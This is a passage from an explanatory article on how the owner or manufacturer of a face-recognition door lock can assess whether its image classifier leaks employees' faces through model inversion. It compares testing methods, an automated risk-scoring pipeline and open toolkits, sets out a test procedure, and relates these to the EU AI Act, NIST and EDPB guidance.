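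For faces, though, computing power is a smaller obstacle than it looks. Smith and colleagues chose default settings that fit on a single graphics processor with 80 GB of memory, and anyone can download the face generator they used. Struppek and colleagues reported that an attack took five minutes per person, so running three variants on forty employees would take about ten hours. Skill is harder to find. Even the inventors of NegLS missed the attack settings that defeated their defence, and a less experienced tester would probably miss more. Ready-made generators are also scarce outside a few popular subjects, so someone assessing a palmprint reader or a vibration sensor might have to train one.

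The main danger of a score that takes little computation is that the owner will stop looking for weaknesses after a good result. For example, the robust-accuracy regression would have made the FaceScrub network trained with Trap-MID look more resilient than it was.

### The methods compared

The table assumes that the owner has a finished network and wants to know what the methods can add.

| Method | Recovery covered | Data and access needed | Computing cost | Control over training | What the result proves |
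|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attack with published settings | Usually identity recovery | Parameters, a generator, photographs for judging | About 5 minutes per person on one graphics processor | None | A success proves leakage. A failure proves little |
| Small adaptive attack set | Whatever the attacks target | The same, plus a reference network | Several times as much | None | A higher floor for the leakage |
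| Robust accuracy | Identity recovery | Parameters, 100 or more labelled photographs, reference networks | Low for the score, high for the references | None for the score | Nothing by itself. A high value is a warning |
| Training–test gap | Membership inference only | Accuracy on training and new photographs | Very low | None | A large gap proves that membership leaks |
| HSIC | None reliably | Parameters and photographs | Low | None | Nothing about leakage |
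| Fisher information bound | Input reconstruction | A smooth encoder and an estimate of the attacker's prior | Moderate | None, but control over any added noise | A minimum average error, if the assumptions hold |
| PAC privacy | Any recovery the owner defines, from a noisy output | Many sample inputs | Many runs of the mechanism | None for an encoder, but control over its noise | A limit on any attacker's success |
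| Differential privacy | Record reconstruction, and likenesses if one person's photographs count as one record | The training set | More than ordinary training | Full | A limit on any attacker's success |
| Exact check of an output | Input reconstruction | Exact parameters and limits on the inputs | Seconds to hours for a few sensors, too much for a camera | None | Whether that output confines the input to a small region |

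No row in the table offers a guarantee against identity recovery for a camera network that the manufacturer trained without noise, such as the one in the lock. The lock's owner can assess the network with attacks and proxies, or ask the manufacturer to retrain it with noise.

### An automated pipeline

*An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline*, published in September 2025, describes an attempt to reduce the whole test to one number. Its developers, at Concurrent Technologies Corporation and the US Military Academy, were concerned with image classifiers in military equipment that an enemy might capture. They reported finding no earlier framework that measured the risk of model inversion.

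The inputs are the target network, a pretrained image generator, public images of the same classes, and vision-language models, which relate pictures to text. An attack produces 10 to 100 reconstructions of each class, and one of the vision-language models writes a caption for every picture. The pipeline then calculates four percentages, called losses because a higher value means that more privacy is lost:

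- Quality loss is ordinary attack accuracy, with an evaluator trained on separate data.
- Feature loss is how often a text classifier can name the right class from the caption alone.
- Label loss is how often a vision-language model picks the right class from the reconstructions.
- Model stealing loss is the accuracy of a copycat network on the target's own training images. To make the copycat, the pipeline trains the evaluator further on the reconstructions.

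The risk score is a weighted sum of the four:

risk = Σ ω_k r_k, where the weights ω_k add up to 1

The developers used equal weights. They call a model low-risk below 55%, medium-risk from 55% to 65% and high-risk above 65%.

The developers ran an attack that looks for the picture that most strongly activates a class. On a dataset with ten classes of animals and vehicles, and with one of the two captioning models they tried, the scores were 69.0% for VGG16, 64.3% for MobileNetV2 and 55.9% for ResNet50. Making 100 reconstructions per class instead of 10 did not significantly change any of the losses, which is useful for an owner with little computing time. The developers also ran the generative attack of Zhang and colleagues against a VGG16 network. Its three configurations took about 12, 37 and 48 hours on a machine with two older graphics processors. The slowest gave a score of 60.7%, which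 moved the network from high to medium risk. The average fell because the label loss was lower than in the first attack, even though the quality and model stealing losses were higher.

An experiment on military vehicles shows a worse problem with averaging. The network sorted pictures into five classes, such as tanks and air defence vehicles. The quality loss was 100%, but the other three losses were 14.6%, 25.8% and 23.3%, so the risk score was 40.9% and the model counted as low-risk. With weights of 0.7 for quality and 0.1 for each of the others, the score would be 76.4%, well into the high-risk range.

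The low score may still be more accurate. The evaluator recognised only about 70% of real test images, so its acceptance of every reconstruction looks like false success. The developers point out that the attack saves only pictures the target network already classifies correctly, and conclude that this measure doesn't capture what the pictures show. To imitate a very well-informed attacker, they refitted the generator and the vision-language models using the network's own training images, and the score rose only to 46.0%.

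The pipeline would work poorly for the lock. A caption such as "a man with a short beard" doesn't identify employee 17, and a vision-language model that has never seen the staff would do little better than guess at random among the forty names. Feature loss and label loss would then both be about 2.5%. Even if the other two losses were 100%, the average would be 51.25%, so a lock that leaked every face would count as low-risk. Similarly, the developers tested only broad classes because these models are weaker at fine distinctions. They also didn't test quantized networks, networks with privacy defences or any attack adapted to its target.

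An owner could still reuse the automation. The four percentages are more informative separately than as an average. For the lock, only the quality loss, measured with a better evaluator, is close to what the owner wants to know.

### Open toolkits

General security toolkits offer less. The documentation of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a widely used open-source library, lists only one model inversion attack, the 2015 method of Fredrikson and colleagues. By default, the attack starts from a blank image and aims for 99% confidence. It fails on deep face classifiers, so an owner who ran this outdated attack on the lock could easily mistake its failure for evidence that the network is private.

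Another tool, from the security company Trail of Bits, covers attackers who can only query the model. *PrivacyRaven* (2021) describes a proof of concept that trains a stand-in for the target network, then trains an inverse network on the stand-in. In a trial on handwritten digits, it reconstructed zeros fairly well, but its reconstructions of rotated eights and nines were poor or ambiguous. The developer called model inversion a "relatively fragile attack" because the best design for the inverse network changes with each classifier. At the time, the tool had no stable interface for the attack.

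Research code is more current. Smith and colleagues have published their code, including the adaptive attacks and evaluation methods, and organised it so that others can apply it to more defences. The model's owner needs someone who can adapt the code, especially for a network that computes with integers.

### A procedure for the lock

The following procedure assumes that the tester has a copy of the network exactly as it runs on the device. The manufacturer already has one, but the building's owner would have to ask for it or pay someone to extract it from the chip. Without a copy, the owner can only test the network by holding pictures up to the camera. At an illustrative five seconds each, 10,000 pictures would take about 14 hours, and label-only attacks may need many queries for each employee.

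The tester first writes down who the attacker is and what kind of recovery they are attempting. For a face-recognition lock, a thief who has the memory chip and a public face generator, and wants a recognisable picture of any employee, is attempting identity recovery with white-box access. If the lock also logs its scores, input reconstruction needs a separate assessment.

Next, the tester checks whether any bound applies, because a good bound may make some later work unnecessary. If the manufacturer trained with differential privacy, the tester needs to know the privacy budget and whether the guarantee covers one photograph or all the photographs of one employee. We assume that the manufacturer trained this lock without differential privacy, so no bound applies.

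The tester then compares the lock's robust accuracy with that of reference networks. An engineer trains these networks, which have the same design as the lock's, on public photographs of forty celebrities and quantizes them in the same way, then attacks each one to establish its minimum leakage. A small manufacturer might manage only two, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training, though a dozen would be better. Two networks can show whether the lock resembles a typical network or a very leaky one, but they are too few for a regression.

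This comparison is less informative on a device than in the laboratory, because the lock rounds its input, which erases any alteration much smaller than one brightness step. Most networks without adversarial training have robust accuracies close to zero for alterations of about one step, so the tester would learn much only from a high value. The manufacturer could test smaller alterations on a simulated copy without the rounding, provided it tests the references the same way.

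The tester then attacks the deployed copy. A reasonable small set of attacks is the Plug-and-Play Attack with its published settings, the two variants that Smith and colleagues devised, one attack that uses only confidence scores and one that uses only labels. The first three use gradients, so they need a smooth substitute for the slope of each rounding step. The tester should run the same attacks on the references. For the lock and two references, the three gradient attacks would take about 30 hours at five minutes per person, and the other two attacks would add to that.

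An open vision-language model running on the company's own computer then scores the saved reconstructions, and people score them too by comparing each one with real photographs. A manufacturer with enough photographs can also score them with a standard classifier and a robust one. Every figure in the next table is invented for illustration.

| Source of the pictures | Robust accuracy at one brightness step | Accepted by the language model | Different people recognised by human judges |
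|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, ordinary training | 4% | 88 of 200 | 19 of 40 |
| Reference, adversarial training | 81% | 149 of 200 | 33 of 40 |
| The lock | 6% | 61 of 200 | 12 of 40 |
| Generator without the lock's network | Not applicable | 9 of 200 | 1 of 40 |

The tester can report that a thief with the chip could recover recognisable pictures of at least 12 of the 40 employees, compared with one by chance. The robust accuracies of the lock and the ordinary reference differ by less than the measurement error on 100 photographs. The lock's lower count, 12 against 19, is weak evidence that it is more private, because the people are different and the attacks may have worked less well on it.

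If the judges had recognised nobody from the lock, the references would matter more, because the report could then state that five named attacks recovered 19 of 40 people from a similar network and none from the lock. This would be useful evidence, but it would not put a limit on what a sixth attack might recover. In either case, the report should list the attacker's assumed access and prior knowledge, the attacks and their settings, the computing time, the evaluators' error rates and the version of the network.

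An owner who only needs to know whether the lock leaks can run one strong attack first. If colleagues recognise the reconstructed faces, the lock leaks and the proxy adds little.

The tester has to repeat the assessment after every update that changes the network, including retraining for a new employee or choosing new step sizes. If the tester keeps the references and their results, the three gradient attacks on a new version take about ten hours. An update doesn't erase copies that a thief already has, so the tester should also consider what someone could learn from the old and new networks together. A new attack is another reason to repeat the assessment, even if the lock hasn't changed.

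### What the AI Act and NIST ask for

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires measures "where appropriate" against several kinds of attack, including "confidentiality attacks", a term that would naturally cover model inversion. The article sets no maximum leakage and prescribes no test, but the Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

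The lock may not be a high-risk system. The European Commission's *Recital 17* page explains that the Act's notion of remote biometric identification excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm someone's identity so that they can unlock a device or enter premises. A lock that also recorded everyone who walked past would be less likely to qualify for that exclusion. Other embedded models, such as those in medical devices, can fall under the high-risk rules as parts of regulated products.

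The Commission's Joint Research Centre (2023) concluded that a covered system may meet the cybersecurity requirement through measures outside the model, though it warned that this may not always be possible. For a device, one such measure would be a chip that makes the parameters hard to read.

The timetable changed in 2026, when an amending regulation known as the AI Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in the areas listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment and law enforcement, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The standards that would let a manufacturer presume compliance are also late. Only one had appeared by October 2026, and it concerns quality management, so manufacturers still have no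 harmonised standard for testing resistance to confidentiality attacks.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a common vocabulary for such attacks in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2). Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) intend it to inform other standards and future practice guides. An owner can use its terms to describe the attacker, but the taxonomy does not include a test that a model can pass. The OECD.AI Policy Navigator still listed the March 2025 edition when its entry was updated in May 2026.

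### When a model counts as anonymous

European data protection law is more demanding about evidence. It does not apply to anonymous information, so a manufacturer might want to argue that the lock's network contains no personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, addressed such claims in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (December 2024). Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, it is insignificantly likely that someone could extract personal data directly from the model and insignificantly likely that queries could produce such data, even by accident. Both likelihoods must take account of all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use.

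The test applies to every person, so a good average is not enough. This limits the value of the reconstruction bounds, most of which concern the average error, and of attack accuracy, which can hide one fully exposed employee. The EDPB also wants authorities to consider direct access to the model and access by unintended third parties. It accepts that a model used only by a company's employees may need different testing from one open to the public. A lock that anyone can buy and dismantle seems closer to the public case.

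The lock's model might not count as anonymous, whatever an inversion test finds. According to the EDPB, a model designed to provide personal data about the people in its training set can't be anonymous, and its examples include a generator that imitates one person's voice. A network built to recognise forty particular people from their photographs arguably belongs in the same group. An inversion test would then help to show how well the manufacturer protects personal data, but it could not show that the model contains no personal data.

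The EDPB's advice on testing largely matches the research on adaptive attacks. It lists model inversion and reconstruction among the attacks to test for, and warns that passing tests against well-known, state-of-the-art attacks is evidence of resistance to those attacks only. It also advises authorities to look for privacy-preserving training, such as differential privacy.

The documents it would ideally expect match the procedure above fairly closely. They describe the assumed attackers, the measures taken at each stage of the model's life, who tested the model and how, and the results. They may also give the ratio of training data to parameters, which matters for record reconstruction. If an authority can't confirm from the documents that the measures were effective, it may find that the controller, the organisation responsible for the data, has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

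The building's owner may have duties too. When a company deploys a model that another company trained and that still contains personal data, the EDPB expects authorities to consider whether the deploying company appropriately checked that the developer processed the data lawfully. This check should be more detailed when using the model poses a greater risk. An owner who buys the lock should therefore ask for the manufacturer's test report before installing it.
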